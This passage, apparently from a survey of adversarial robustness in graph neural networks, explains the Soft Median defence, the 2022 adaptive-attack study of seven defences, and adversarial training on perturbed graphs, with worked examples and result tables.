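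This is close to 1.03, the average of the three genuine values. In a graph network, each link also has a weight $a_v$ from the adjacency matrix. The defence therefore uses the weighted median, multiplies $s_v$ by $a_v$, and rescales the products so that their sum equals that of the original link weights. When $T$ is very large, this reduces to the GCN's aggregation.

The Soft Median also has a breakdown point of one half at any finite $T$, but the temperature decides how much harm a hostile minority can do. In the example the result is 0.99 at $T=0.2$, 1.02 at $T=1$ and 0.46 at $T=5$. The most harmful value for a single hostile neighbour is not an extreme one, because extreme values lose nearly all their weight. By the formula, the worst choice at $T=1$ is about −0.1, which lowers the result to 0.89. At $T=20$ it is about −21, which lowers the result to −1.2 and flips its sign. A breakdown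 point of one half therefore rules out unlimited damage, but a much smaller shift can be enough to change a prediction. (RUNG, a later defence, tries to remove the bias that remains in median-like estimates.)

A very low temperature also has a drawback, because the network then uses only one or two neighbours. Geisler and colleagues chose $T$ by a rough grid search, which typically gave 0.2 or 0.5 on small graphs and higher values on larger ones. On their largest graph, lowering $T$ at first increased robustness and slightly reduced accuracy, but below a certain point it reduced both.

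### Nodes with few links

A median is reliable only when most of its inputs are genuine, and most nodes in a citation graph have few links. In the earlier example, the target paper $t$ has the value 1 and its only neighbour $a$ has 2. The attacker links $t$ to a paper with the value −4. Without degree normalisation, the Soft Median at $T=1$ is 1.24, while the average is −0.33, so the defence prevents the flip. If the attacker adds a second paper with the value −4, half the inputs come from the attacker. The median falls to −1.5 and the Soft Median to −1.86, which is worse than the average of −1.25.

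A node with $d$ links has $d+1$ genuine inputs, counting its own. It reaches the breakdown point when it has as many hostile inputs as genuine ones, which takes $d+1$ changes: one for a paper with no links, two for a paper with one link, and eleven for a paper with ten. Deleting a genuine link counts as one change, just as adding a hostile link does.

In their certificate tests, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann found that the Soft Medoid's advantage in a GCN grew with the number of links. To help the other nodes, both versions of the defence first replace the adjacency matrix with personalised PageRank scores:

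$$\Pi = \alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big)^{-1} = \alpha\sum_{k\ge 0}(1-\alpha)^k\,(D^{-1}A)^k .$$

As in GRAND+, row $t$ describes a random walk from $t$, but here the walk returns to $t$ at each step with probability $\alpha$, usually set to 0.15. The entries give the share of time the walk spends at each node, and the defence keeps only the 64 largest in each row. A paper with one link can then have up to 64 weighted neighbours, so the median is taken over more values. This step comes from graph diffusion convolution (GDC), so the full defence is called Soft-Median-GDC.

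In the table, PageRank alone hardly raised the certificate score. PageRank and the Soft Medoid together made nodes with few links up to eight times as robust by this measure as in a GCN. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the Soft Medoid. The only version without PageRank that the paper lists beside these results scored 1.86, but it used $T=50$, which is nearly a plain average.

PageRank can also help the attacker. In the example, $a$ is linked only to $t$. Suppose the attacker links $t$ to a paper in a tightly connected group of a few dozen neural-network papers. Half of the walk's steps from $t$ now lead into this group, and the walk rarely returns to $t$ before the next restart. By the formula above, the group collects about two thirds of the weight, so this single link pushes $t$ past the breakdown point. The extra neighbours protect a node most when its genuine neighbourhood is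 well connected.

### Tests on small graphs

Geisler and colleagues first attacked the Soft Median with changes computed on a GCN, as was usual at the time. They then ran PR-BCD, their memory-saving version of projected gradient descent, on the defended network itself, which few defence papers did. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Cora-ML under evasion attacks, with budgets as a share of all links.

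| Attack | GCN | GCN with PageRank | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 84.2 | 82.4 |
| 10%, computed on a GCN | 64.5 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| 10%, direct | 63.5 | 64.5 | 69.0 |
| 25%, direct | 47.8 | 53.2 | 61.5 |
| 100%, direct | 14.1 | 40.0 | 52.3 |

At a budget of 10%, the direct attack cut the Soft Median's lead over the GCN from 10.7 to 5.5 points. An MLP, which ignores the links, reaches about 60% accuracy on this graph. The GCN fell to that level at a budget of around 10%, and the Soft Median at between 25% and 50%, so the defence extended the range of budgets over which the links were still useful.

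The results also depended on which direct attack was used. A greedy variant, which rarely reverses a change, left the Soft Median with 74.9% accuracy at a budget of 10%, almost 6 points more than PR-BCD did. Against the GCN, the greedy attack was slightly stronger than PR-BCD. Testing only the greedy attack would therefore have made the defence look about twice as effective as it was.

Another measurement may explain why the gains are moderate. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 25%, the Soft Median's aggregated vectors moved about 20% less than those of a GCN-style sum, a much smaller reduction than the breakdown point might lead one to expect.

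### Tests on large graphs

For large graphs, Geisler and colleagues combined the Soft Median with PPRGo, a scalable network that runs an MLP on each node's features and then aggregates the results once, using PageRank scores as weights. They could not attack the whole test set directly on these graphs, because the gradient through PageRank requires inverting a matrix with a row for every node. The global attacks in the next table are therefore transfer attacks, again with a budget of 10%. Products is a graph of 2.4 million items sold by Amazon.

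| Network | ogbn-arxiv, clean | ogbn-arxiv, attacked | Products, clean | Products, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.6 | 23.5 | 75.1 | 46.5 |
| PPRGo | 69.9 | 50.7 | 75.7 | 67.2 |
| PPRGo with Soft Median | 68.4 | 56.7 | 74.9 | 69.5 |

Most of the improvement over the GCN comes from PPRGo, which is not a defence. The Soft Median adds 6.0 points on ogbn-arxiv and 2.3 on Products.

Direct attacks on single nodes gave the opposite result. On Products, PR-BCD with a budget of half the target's links changed the prediction for 99% of targets with a GCN, 93% with PPRGo, and 14% with PPRGo plus the Soft Median. PPRGo may therefore have done well in the table mainly because changes computed on a GCN transfer badly to it. On a citation graph of 111 million papers, attacks with the same budget fooled PPRGo on 88% of targets without the Soft Median and 28% with it, though these figures come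 from only 40 nodes.

The paper's summary overstates the defence's effect on Products. It gives a drop in the attack success rate from around 90% to 1%, but the detailed results list 14% for PR-BCD at that budget. The only figure near 1% is for DICE, the much weaker random attack.

The gains were smaller on Cora-ML, where attacks with the same budget fooled a GCN on 64% of targets, PPRGo on 43% and PPRGo with the Soft Median on 33%. This is probably partly because nodes in Cora-ML have fewer links. A paper there often has only two or three, while a typical node in Products has about 50. An attacker who adds 25 links to a Products node therefore controls a third of its neighbourhood, and the median still includes 50 genuine values.

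### The later adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues, among them Geisler, later built a stronger attack on Soft-Median-GDC. The defence computes distances to the median only for a node's current neighbours. Other nodes have no weight, so the gradient for linking to them is zero, as it is for pairs below GNNGuard's cut-off. To give every candidate link a gradient, they computed the distances for all nodes during the attack and dropped the hard cut in the PageRank step. As before, they measured the damage on the unmodified defence.

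The attack's starting point also mattered. For evasion, they started projected gradient descent from changes that a similar attack had found on a GCN. That was not enough for poisoning, so they started Meta-PGD from changes found on ProGNN, as they had for GRAND.

These attacks lowered the robustness estimate further than those in the defence's original evaluation. Attacks on single nodes used neighbours with fairly similar features, which the Soft Median does not treat as outliers. This pattern disappeared in global attacks, perhaps because many changes together shift what counts as an outlier. Link deletions also played a larger part than in attacks on most other defences, which would make sense if removing a genuine value helps the attacker as much as adding an adversarial one.

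Across all the defences tested, attacks on single nodes succeeded about equally often for nodes with few and many links, provided the number of changes the attacker was allowed to make was a fixed percentage of the node's links. Having many links therefore protects a node only against an attacker limited to the same number of changes for every node.

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test Soft-Median-GDC against the greedy brute-force search, which was the most effective attack on single nodes for most defences. The search runs the defended network on every possible change, and recomputing PageRank each time would have taken too much computation. Soft-Median-GDC's single-node results may therefore look better than those of other defences partly because it was tested against a weaker set of attacks.

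## The 2022 test of seven defences with attacks designed against each

The adaptive attacks on RGCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC described so far come mainly from a study that Mujkanovic and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022. In image recognition, Carlini and Wagner had used such attacks in 2017 to get round ten methods for detecting manipulated images. A year later, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences, all seven of which had seemed strong only because they gave attackers misleading gradients. Adaptive attacks then became the standard test for image defences, but almost nobody used them on graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted to know how much this had inflated the reported robustness of graph defences.

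### Choosing and testing the defences

The 2022 test chose its seven defences from 49 collected from major conferences and journals. The 49 were grouped by whether they change the graph, the training or the architecture, and each group was subdivided. One defence was taken from each subdivision, usually the most cited, with preference for those with public code. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN clean the graph before training, and ProGNN learns a cleaned graph during training. GRAND changes the training, while GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC change the architecture. The list was fixed before any experiment was run, and every attacked defence was reported, so the seven could not have been chosen because they had proved easy to break. But they are only 14% of the 49, and the most cited defence of its kind may not be the most robust.

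The tests used two citation graphs, Cora ML (2,485 papers and 5,069 links) and Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,668 links). The graph called Cora ML is probably the largest connected part of the original Cora, because the 1,433 features listed for it are those of Cora. Each graph had five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

Global attacks could change up to 15% of the links, or 760 on Cora ML. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six groups, with degrees from 1 to 25. The budget for each target went up to 200% of its degree, enough to delete all its links and add the same number of new ones.

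Many defences did badly with their original settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned them to resist adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They also retuned the GCN, because otherwise a defence could have beaten it merely by having better settings. The tuned GCN has 64 hidden units instead of 16, and it drops 90% of them at random in each training step instead of 50%.

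For every budget, the study kept the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved. These attacks included ones computed for the other networks in the study, although those seldom lowered the result further. For comparison, the study also ran non-adaptive attacks, computed on an untuned GCN. The local attack was always Nettack. The global attack was the strongest of several methods at each budget, so it was probably somewhat harsher than the tests in most defence papers.

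### The RAUC score

Defences can rank differently at different budgets, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise each global test with the relative area under the curve, or RAUC. Let $c(b)$ be the accuracy under the strongest known attack with budget $b$, and let $a_{\text{MLP}}$ be the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores the links. The score is proportional to

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

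where $b_0$ is the budget at which the network falls to the level of the MLP. They scale the result so that an MLP scores 0 and a network that always classifies every node correctly scores 1.

Suppose the MLP reaches 60% accuracy, and a network's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% on the clean graph to 60% at a budget of 6%. The area between the two is $\tfrac12\times 24\times 6 = 72$. A perfect network would stay 40 points above the MLP over budgets from 0 to 15%, for an area of 600, so the RAUC is $72/600 = 0.12$. Even a network that stayed at 84% under every attack would score only 0.60, so low scores are normal.

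A large fall in RAUC can correspond to a modest fall in accuracy. If a weaker attack needed a budget of 10% to bring the same network down to 60% accuracy, the RAUC would be 0.20. The RAUC under the stronger attack is 40% lower, but at a budget of 3% the network's accuracy is still 72%, compared with 76.8% under the weaker attack.

The local tests need no such cut-off, because almost every target is misclassified within the largest budget. Their score is the ordinary area under the curve of correctly classified targets.

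### Designing the attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the same six steps for each defence:

1. Work out how the defence operates. A filter, an extra loss term and a new aggregation rule call for different attacks.
2. Look for cheap successes, such as changes that already fooled a related network, or a brute-force search that needs no gradients.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defence itself. The fast gradient attack (FGA), which flips the links with the most promising gradients in a single step, is good for quick trials. PGD comes next, and for poisoning, attacks that differentiate through training.
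4. Fix the gradients where the defence makes them unstable or zero. The attacker may alter or remove the offending part in his own copy, but must measure the damage on the intact defence.
5. Choose a loss that reflects whether the attack is succeeding.
6. Tune the attack. Metattack, for example, became stronger when the attacker trained his copy of the network with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a popular optimiser.

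The fifth step is necessary because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and a network gives the classes probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) on one altered graph and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) on another. The cross-entropy is 0.92 on the first graph and 0.80 on the second, so an attacker who maximises it would choose the first graph, where the prediction is still right.

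The margin avoids this error. With $z_c$ as the network's score for class $c$ before it converts the scores to probabilities, the margin of a node with true class $y$ is

$$m = \max_{c\neq y} z_c - z_y .$$

This difference is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the node. The same difference computed from probabilities is the probability margin, which is −0.10 on the first graph in the example and +0.05 on the second.

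For global attacks, averaging the raw margins still rewards changes that make a wrong prediction more wrong. Geisler and colleagues had therefore proposed averaging $\tanh(m)$, which levels off on both sides of zero. Raising one node's margin from 5 to 6 adds 1 to the sum of the raw margins, and so does raising another's from −0.5 to 0.5, which flips its prediction. With the tanh, the first change adds less than 0.0001 and the second adds 0.92. In almost all the global tests, the probability margin and the tanh margin produced stronger attacks than the cross-entropy variant.

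For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues also introduced Meta-PGD. Like Metattack, it computes gradients through training, but it adjusts all candidate changes together, as PGD does, so it can undo an early choice that turns out badly. Unlike Meta-PGD, Metattack can produce the attacks for all smaller budgets from a single run with a large budget.

Meta-PGD was slightly stronger than Metattack overall, though not in every case. For global evasion, PGD was almost always the strongest attack. In the local tests, the brute-force search was usually the strongest attack, while many defences held up well against Nettack, the attack used most often in the papers that proposed them.

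### Results

Adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by about 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The table gives each network's RAUC on Cora ML under global attacks, both for graphs altered to fool the tuned GCN or ProGNN and for graphs altered to fool that network itself.

| Network | Poisoning, made for GCN | Poisoning, made for ProGNN | Poisoning, made for itself | Evasion, made for GCN | Evasion, made for itself |
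|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

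Every defence beats the GCN on graphs altered to attack the GCN, as the original papers had reported. Most of that lead disappears when the graphs are altered to attack each network specifically. GNNGuard has the best poisoning score in the first comparison but falls below the GCN in the second. The average drop in the table is about 43%, or about 36% without SVD-GCN.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers claimed. The largest advantage in the table is for evasion, where Soft-Median-GDC scored 0.29 and the tuned GCN scored 0.21.

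All these scores are upper bounds on robustness, and the bounds are probably looser for the defences than for the GCN. Many researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, while one team designed most of the attacks on the defences. Better attacks are therefore more likely to lower the defences' scores than the GCN's, so it is harder to dismiss the poor results as unfair to the defences.

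RGCN scored almost the same as the GCN. For global poisoning it scored 0.11, between the GCN's 0.12 under the attack designed against it and the GCN's 0.10 on ProGNN's graphs. For global evasion, RGCN scored 0.22 and the GCN 0.21. Knowledge of the defence helped the attacker less than it did against GNNGuard, but RGCN's lead over the GCN was smaller to begin with. For local poisoning and local evasion, Mujkanovic and colleagues show only curves. They conclude that most defences gained little or nothing in these settings and do not name RGCN as an exception.

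The results also depended on the graph. On Citeseer, the RAUC under adaptive global attacks was about 0.06 at most, so the differences between defences are tiny in absolute terms. This is probably because an MLP comes closer to a GCN on Citeseer, so the links add less. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora ML. Its settings may have contributed, since more propagation steps probably make it easier to attack, and the study's list of settings gives it eight steps on Cora ML but two on Citeseer. The study's general description of GRAND gives two steps.

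Networks with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to be more robust. In image recognition, by contrast, more robust networks are often less accurate. Part of the pattern comes from the score, because each curve starts at the clean accuracy. If the network in the RAUC example started at 82% instead of 84% and lost accuracy at the same rate, its score would fall from 0.12 to 0.10, though it would be no more sensitive to each changed link. The networks were also tuned for both accuracy and robustness. The results therefore show that a network can have both, but they are weaker evidence that one leads to the other.

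The successful attacks differed between defences. In local attacks, about 2% of the changes against the GCN deleted links, compared with 14% against GNNGuard and 17% against Soft-Median-GDC. In global attacks, nodes failed at similar rates regardless of how many links they had, contrary to the common assumption that nodes with few links are easier to attack.

### SVD-GCN, the extreme case

SVD-GCN, which Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2020, simplifies the adjacency matrix before training an ordinary GCN on it. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a number that measures its strength. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns, 50 of them in this study. The idea came from the observation that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weak patterns, so discarding these should remove the attack.

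A small graph shows why this works against some links but not others. The graph has a hub with 25 neighbours, which have no other links, and a separate pair of nodes that an attacker has joined. The hub's part of the matrix consists of two patterns of strength 5, and the pair's part consists of two patterns of strength 1. If the defence keeps the two strongest patterns, it removes the attacker's link. If the attacker instead links one node of the pair to the hub, the hub has 26 neighbours and the whole matrix consists of two patterns of strength $\sqrt{26}\approx 5.1$, so the defence keeps the new link in full.

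An attacker therefore needs to know which links will survive, and the gradients through the SVD are too unstable to tell him. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the low-rank approximation (LRA) in the attacker's copy with

$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ\text{Weight}(A).$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes and $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The weight of each link measures how well it fits the strong patterns of the original matrix. With these weights, the attack has usable gradients and puts its budget into links that the defence will keep. The same weights improved Nettack, which otherwise wasted changes on links that the approximation removed.

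With a budget of 2.5% of the links in Cora ML, about 127 changes, global poisoning reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24%. Global evasion with a 5% budget reduced it to 9%, below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes. The other networks stayed above 70% at the same budgets. As in the hub example, the harmful links went to well-connected nodes. These typically had about 20 links, compared with about two for the nodes involved in global attacks on the GCN. Changing a strong pattern also alters the simplified matrix for many pairs of nodes at once, which may explain why so few links did so much damage.

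Entezari and colleagues had already tried an attack on SVD-GCN, one of the few adaptive tests in earlier defence papers. They took Nettack's changes to the links and altered the strongest patterns in them to get them past the defence. This produced fractional weights between many pairs of nodes, which goes far beyond adding a few links. Even with this extra freedom, the attack did much less damage than the one in 2022, so even an adaptive attack can be too weak to show how robust a defence is.

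### ProGNN, the laborious case

ProGNN treats the graph itself as something to learn. It replaces $A$ with a matrix $S$ of adjustable link weights and alternates between training the network on $S$ and improving $S$. Its loss has roughly the form

$$\ell_{\text{train}}(S,\theta)+\beta_1\lVert S-A\rVert_F^2+\beta_2\lVert S\rVert_1+\beta_3\lVert S\rVert_*+\beta_4\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 .$$

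The first term is the classification loss, the second keeps $S$ close to the given graph, and the third favours few links. The fourth, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the strengths of the patterns in $S$, so it favours a simple matrix, as SVD-GCN does. The last term discourages links between nodes with different features, as Jaccard-GCN does.

Attacking ProGNN required several adjustments. When Mujkanovic and colleagues computed an evasion attack and trained ProGNN on the resulting graph, the attack worked only if training used the same random seed as the copy they had attacked. To make the attack work across seeds, they trained several copies with different seeds and picked one at random for each PGD step. They left the nuclear norm out of these copies because it made training very slow and blocked the gradients of the poisoning attack. Leaving it out did not weaken the attack. They also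 restarted PGD from random points when it found nothing harmful. Meta-PGD stalled quickly, so they started it from changes to the graph that had worked against a GCN.

The attack needed all of these measures together. With them, ProGNN scored 0.10 for poisoning and 0.21 for evasion, the same as the GCN's lowest scores. If the test had stopped after the first attempt, ProGNN would have looked robust only because the attacker did not know its random seed.

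### The transfer matrix and the unit test

Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the strongest global attack on each of the eight networks to all the others, to find out how effective an attack is when its graphs were made for a different network. In 15 of 16 cases (eight networks, each under poisoning and evasion), the most effective attack on a network was the one made for it. The exception was the GCN under poisoning, where graphs made for ProGNN did more damage than graphs made for the GCN itself.

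Poisoned graphs made for ProGNN did nearly as well as tailored graphs against most of the defences. Leaving out SVD-GCN and ProGNN itself, the average poisoning score in the table is 0.19 with graphs made for the GCN, 0.13 with graphs made for ProGNN, and 0.11 with tailored graphs. The graphs made for ProGNN had no such advantage in evasion. The poisoned graphs made for RGCN and ProGNN were the strongest or nearly the strongest pair in every case.

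Attacks on SVD-GCN, by contrast, hardly transferred to other networks. The poisoned graphs that reduced its score to 0.02 left every other network with a score between 0.48 and 0.55. Strong attacks can therefore have almost nothing in common, so a fixed set of altered graphs is unlikely to expose every weak defence.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a unit test for new defences. If any of the graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case, and nobody needs to design a new attack to prove it. A defence that passes has met only a minimum requirement and must still be tested with an adaptive attack designed against it.

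A defence can do well on graphs made to attack other networks and still be weak, as SVD-GCN shows. On the most harmful set of these graphs, its poisoning score is 0.14, but its real score is at most 0.02. Because 0.14 is higher than any other network in the study scores under its strongest attack, SVD-GCN would have looked like the best defence if it had been invented after 2022 and tested only on these graphs.

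### Limits of the test

Cora ML and Citeseer are small graphs in which most links join papers of the same class (80% in Cora ML and 74% in Citeseer). The results therefore provide little evidence about graphs where linked nodes usually differ in class. Most of the defences could not run on much larger graphs, although a filter similar to Jaccard-GCN also failed in a separate test on a graph of 170,000 papers.

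Real attackers rarely know as much as the attacker in these tests. By the table's figures, GNNGuard would be a good choice against an attacker who knows only the GCN. But this protection depends on the attacker not knowing that GNNGuard is in use, and even then it is only partial. Poisoned graphs made for ProGNN, which can be made without knowing about GNNGuard, cut GNNGuard's score from 0.26 to 0.15.

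The attacks changed only links, so the results do not show how the defences cope with altered features or added nodes. The local poisoning tests were weaker than the others because they reused changes from evasion attacks instead of differentiating through training. The study left out adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked graphs. This was the largest group of defences outside the seven and might have produced better results.

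### Adoption of the standard up to 2026

*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023), which proposed new attacks based on certificates, called almost all empirical defences ineffective against adaptive attacks. So it tested its attacks only against adversarial training.

*Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for example, compared its new network, CSGNN, with a GCN on the published graphs of the unit test, in addition to the usual attacks. The paper presents the good results as further evidence of robustness. By the reasoning of Mujkanovic and colleagues, the results show only that attacks made for older networks did not defeat CSGNN.

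The term "adaptive attack" has become looser. In *GPromptShield*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) protect a method that adapts a pre-trained graph network to a new task by adding small learned vectors to the node features. Their defence gives special vectors to nodes that look suspicious, for instance because their neighbours have different features. They describe their adaptive tests as white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows every detail of the defence. But the tests use about 2,700 graphs from the 2022 unit test, which were made without knowledge of GPromptShield, so they are transfer attacks for this defence.

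Tests with standard attacks also remain common. In 2025, *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* measured robustness with random links, Metattack and PGD. For their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran both a transfer and an adaptive version of PR-BCD, but they excluded attacks designed to get round a particular defence because they wanted to study a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Their benchmark therefore measures something different from the 2022 study and can't replace that kind of adaptive test.

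*RGDM* (2026) comes closer to the standard. It uses a diffusion model to generate additional graph structure, then trains an existing robust network, SG-GSR, on it. In the main experiments, the attack comes first, so the attacker cannot respond to the defence. An appendix adds attackers who know the method. One alters the graph after RGDM has added its structure, and another differentiates through the step that selects links. RGDM kept a statistically significant lead over SG-GSR, and the paper limits its claim to the attacks and the single budget it tested.

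## Adversarial training on perturbed graphs

The 2022 test did not include adversarial training, one of the few defences that have held up in image recognition. In each training step, an attack algorithm searches for harmful changes to the graph, and the network learns to classify the nodes correctly despite them. GRAND's consistency loss also uses altered copies of the graph, but the alterations are random.

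### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert A'-A\rVert_0\le 2\Delta}\;\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is an evasion attack, limited to $\Delta$ link changes, on the current network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked graph. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so in practice training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights on the altered graph, which is discarded before the next attack.

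In 2019, Xu and colleagues used their PGD attack for what they describe as the first optimisation-based adversarial training of graph networks. They took 20 PGD steps before each weight update and increased the GCN's hidden units from 16 to 32 because the task is harder. Training needed 1,000 updates instead of 200.

They then attacked the trained networks directly. The table shows the percentage of Cora test nodes that the networks misclassified at different training and attack budgets.

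| Attack budget | No adversarial training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Training with a perturbation budget of 5% removed more than half of the damage from a 5% attack and did not raise the error on the clean graph. Against a 10% attack, however, the same network did hardly better than an undefended one. Training at 20% gave some protection at every attack budget but raised the error on the clean graph by about three points. Xu and colleagues recommended a training budget of 10%.

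### Virtual adversarial training

Another line of work from 2019 perturbs the node features instead of the links. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues had developed for other kinds of data, trains the network to give nearly the same prediction after the most harmful small change to its input. It compares the new prediction with the one before the change, not with the true class, so it can use unlabelled nodes.

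Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, applied this to the GCN by adding the following term to the training loss:

$$\frac1N\sum_u D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid X_u)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid X_u+r_u)\big),\qquad r_u=\arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\epsilon}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid X_u)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid X_u+r)\big).$$

$X_u$ contains the features of every node that influences the prediction for $u$, and $r_u$ is the perturbation. To find $r_u$, the method takes a tiny random step from $r=0$, computes the gradient of the divergence at the new point, and scales it to length $\epsilon$. The random step is needed because the two predictions are identical at $r=0$, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

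On a graph, these perturbations interfere with each other. A paper influences the predictions for all the papers near it, so if training perturbs the input for every node at once, many perturbations add up in that paper's features. The sum can exceed the limit $\epsilon$, and it is no longer the worst case for any single node. Deng and colleagues offer two remedies. The first perturbs the input only for a random sample of nodes, chosen far enough apart that no paper influences the predictions for two of them. In a two-layer GCN, that means at least five links apart. The second optimises a single perturbation matrix for the whole graph over ten steps, with a penalty on its size.

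Training with perturbations chosen to do harm raised accuracy more than training with random ones. On Citeseer, accuracy rose from 70.3% for a plain GCN to 71.4% with random perturbations, 73.0% with ordinary virtual adversarial training and 74.0% with the optimised matrix. On Cora, the figures were 81.5%, 82.3%, 82.8% and 83.6%. But these are all accuracies on clean graphs. As evidence of robustness, Deng and colleagues show that the trained networks' predictions change less under the perturbations used in training, which is what the extra loss term rewards.

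For each node, *Graph Adversarial Training* (2019) looks for the small feature change that makes the node's prediction differ most from those of its neighbours, then penalises the difference. Each update needs only one extra forward pass and one extra backward pass. Combined with the virtual adversarial term, the method reached 73.7% accuracy on Citeseer and 82.6% on Cora, compared with 69.3% and 81.4% for the paper's own GCN. The penalty assumes that neighbours belong to the same class, so if an attacker has already linked a theory paper to a neural-network paper, the penalty pulls their predictions together.

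A third paper from that year, *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019), reduces computation by perturbing only certain entries of the sparse feature matrix.

A network can be stable under every small feature change and still fail after one added link. In the earlier example, the target paper $t$ has the value 1 and its neighbour $a$ has 2, and adding one link to a paper with the value −4 flips the GCN's prediction. To flip it by changing only the features of $t$ and $a$, an attacker would have to lower their values by a total of 3, which removes all the evidence for "theory".

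### Three reasons for leaving it out

Mujkanovic and colleagues gave three reasons for excluding adversarial training from their study:

1. It needs the clean graph. Under a poisoning attack the defender has only the altered one, and training the network to be stable around that graph might even reinforce the attack.
2. An adaptive poisoning attack would be very expensive, because the attacker has to differentiate through a training run that itself contains many attacks. With Xu and colleagues' settings, that would be 20,000 PGD steps.
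3. It was unclear whether adversarial training on links worked at all. They attributed the gains reported so far to additional tricks such as self-training, and thought the question needed a paper of its own.

Self-training first trains one network on the labelled nodes in the usual way. This network predicts a class, called a pseudo-label, for every unlabelled node. A second network then trains on all nodes, using the pseudo-labels in place of the missing labels.

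### How a network can remember the answers

A year later, the same research group devoted a paper to the subject, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023). It compared a GCN on Cora under normal training, adversarial training, self-training, and adversarial training combined with self-training. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training added only a little more, and without self-training it could make the network less robust. The pattern was the same for other architectures, for a training budget of 5% instead of 10%, and on Citeseer.

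They trace this to how researchers had tested these defences. In the usual setting, called transductive, the test nodes and their links are already present during training, and only their labels are missing. If the attacker changes the graph after training, the defender can store the clean version from training and run the network on it instead of the altered one. The predictions never change, so accuracy under attack equals accuracy on the clean graph.

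Storing a copy of the clean graph also solves the min-max problem, at least when the loss is the number of errors on the test nodes. The attacker can always choose to change nothing, so no network can do better under attack than on the clean graph. A network with the lowest possible clean error and a stored copy of the graph reaches that limit. A defence can therefore do well on this test without having learned anything about attacks.

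Pseudo-labels allow a network to do something similar without storing the graph. Take a theory paper $p$ without a label whose own words point slightly the wrong way, so its value is −1. Its only neighbour has the value 4 and no other links. With a single aggregation step, as in the earlier examples, the score for $p$ is

$$-\frac12+\frac42=1.5,$$

and the first network correctly assigns the pseudo-label "theory". Now the second network trains under attack. If the attack deletes the link, $p$ is left with its own value of −1, and the prediction is wrong.

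Suppose $p$ contains a word that no other paper in the graph uses. Training can give this word a weight of +5 and ignore the links. The score for $p$ is then $-1+5=4$ whatever the attacker does, so a robustness test on this graph counts $p$ as correct at every budget.

After training, a new theory paper $p'$ appears, also with the value −1 and a neighbour with the value 4, but without that word. The second network ignores the neighbour, gives $p'$ a score of −1 and misclassifies it, even without an attack. A plain GCN would have given it a score of 1.5 and classified it correctly.

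Gosch and colleagues produced this effect on real graphs. They trained GPRGNN, a network that can learn to ignore links, against attacks with a budget of 100% of the links, using pseudo-labels from the clean graph. On Cora it reached 82.0% accuracy, and the most harmful of four attacks at the same budget lowered this only to 80.6%. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy quickly. The words in the papers cannot explain this result alone, since Kipf and Welling's MLP reached only 55.1% on Cora. The information in the links had entered through the pseudo-labels, and GPRGNN had memorised each paper's class.

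### Testing on unseen nodes

In an inductive test, the test nodes and their links are added to the graph only after training. Remembering the old graph does not help with new nodes, so neither of the two tricks works. Gosch and colleagues argue that research on evasion should always use this setting, because robustness to later changes matters most for graphs that change.

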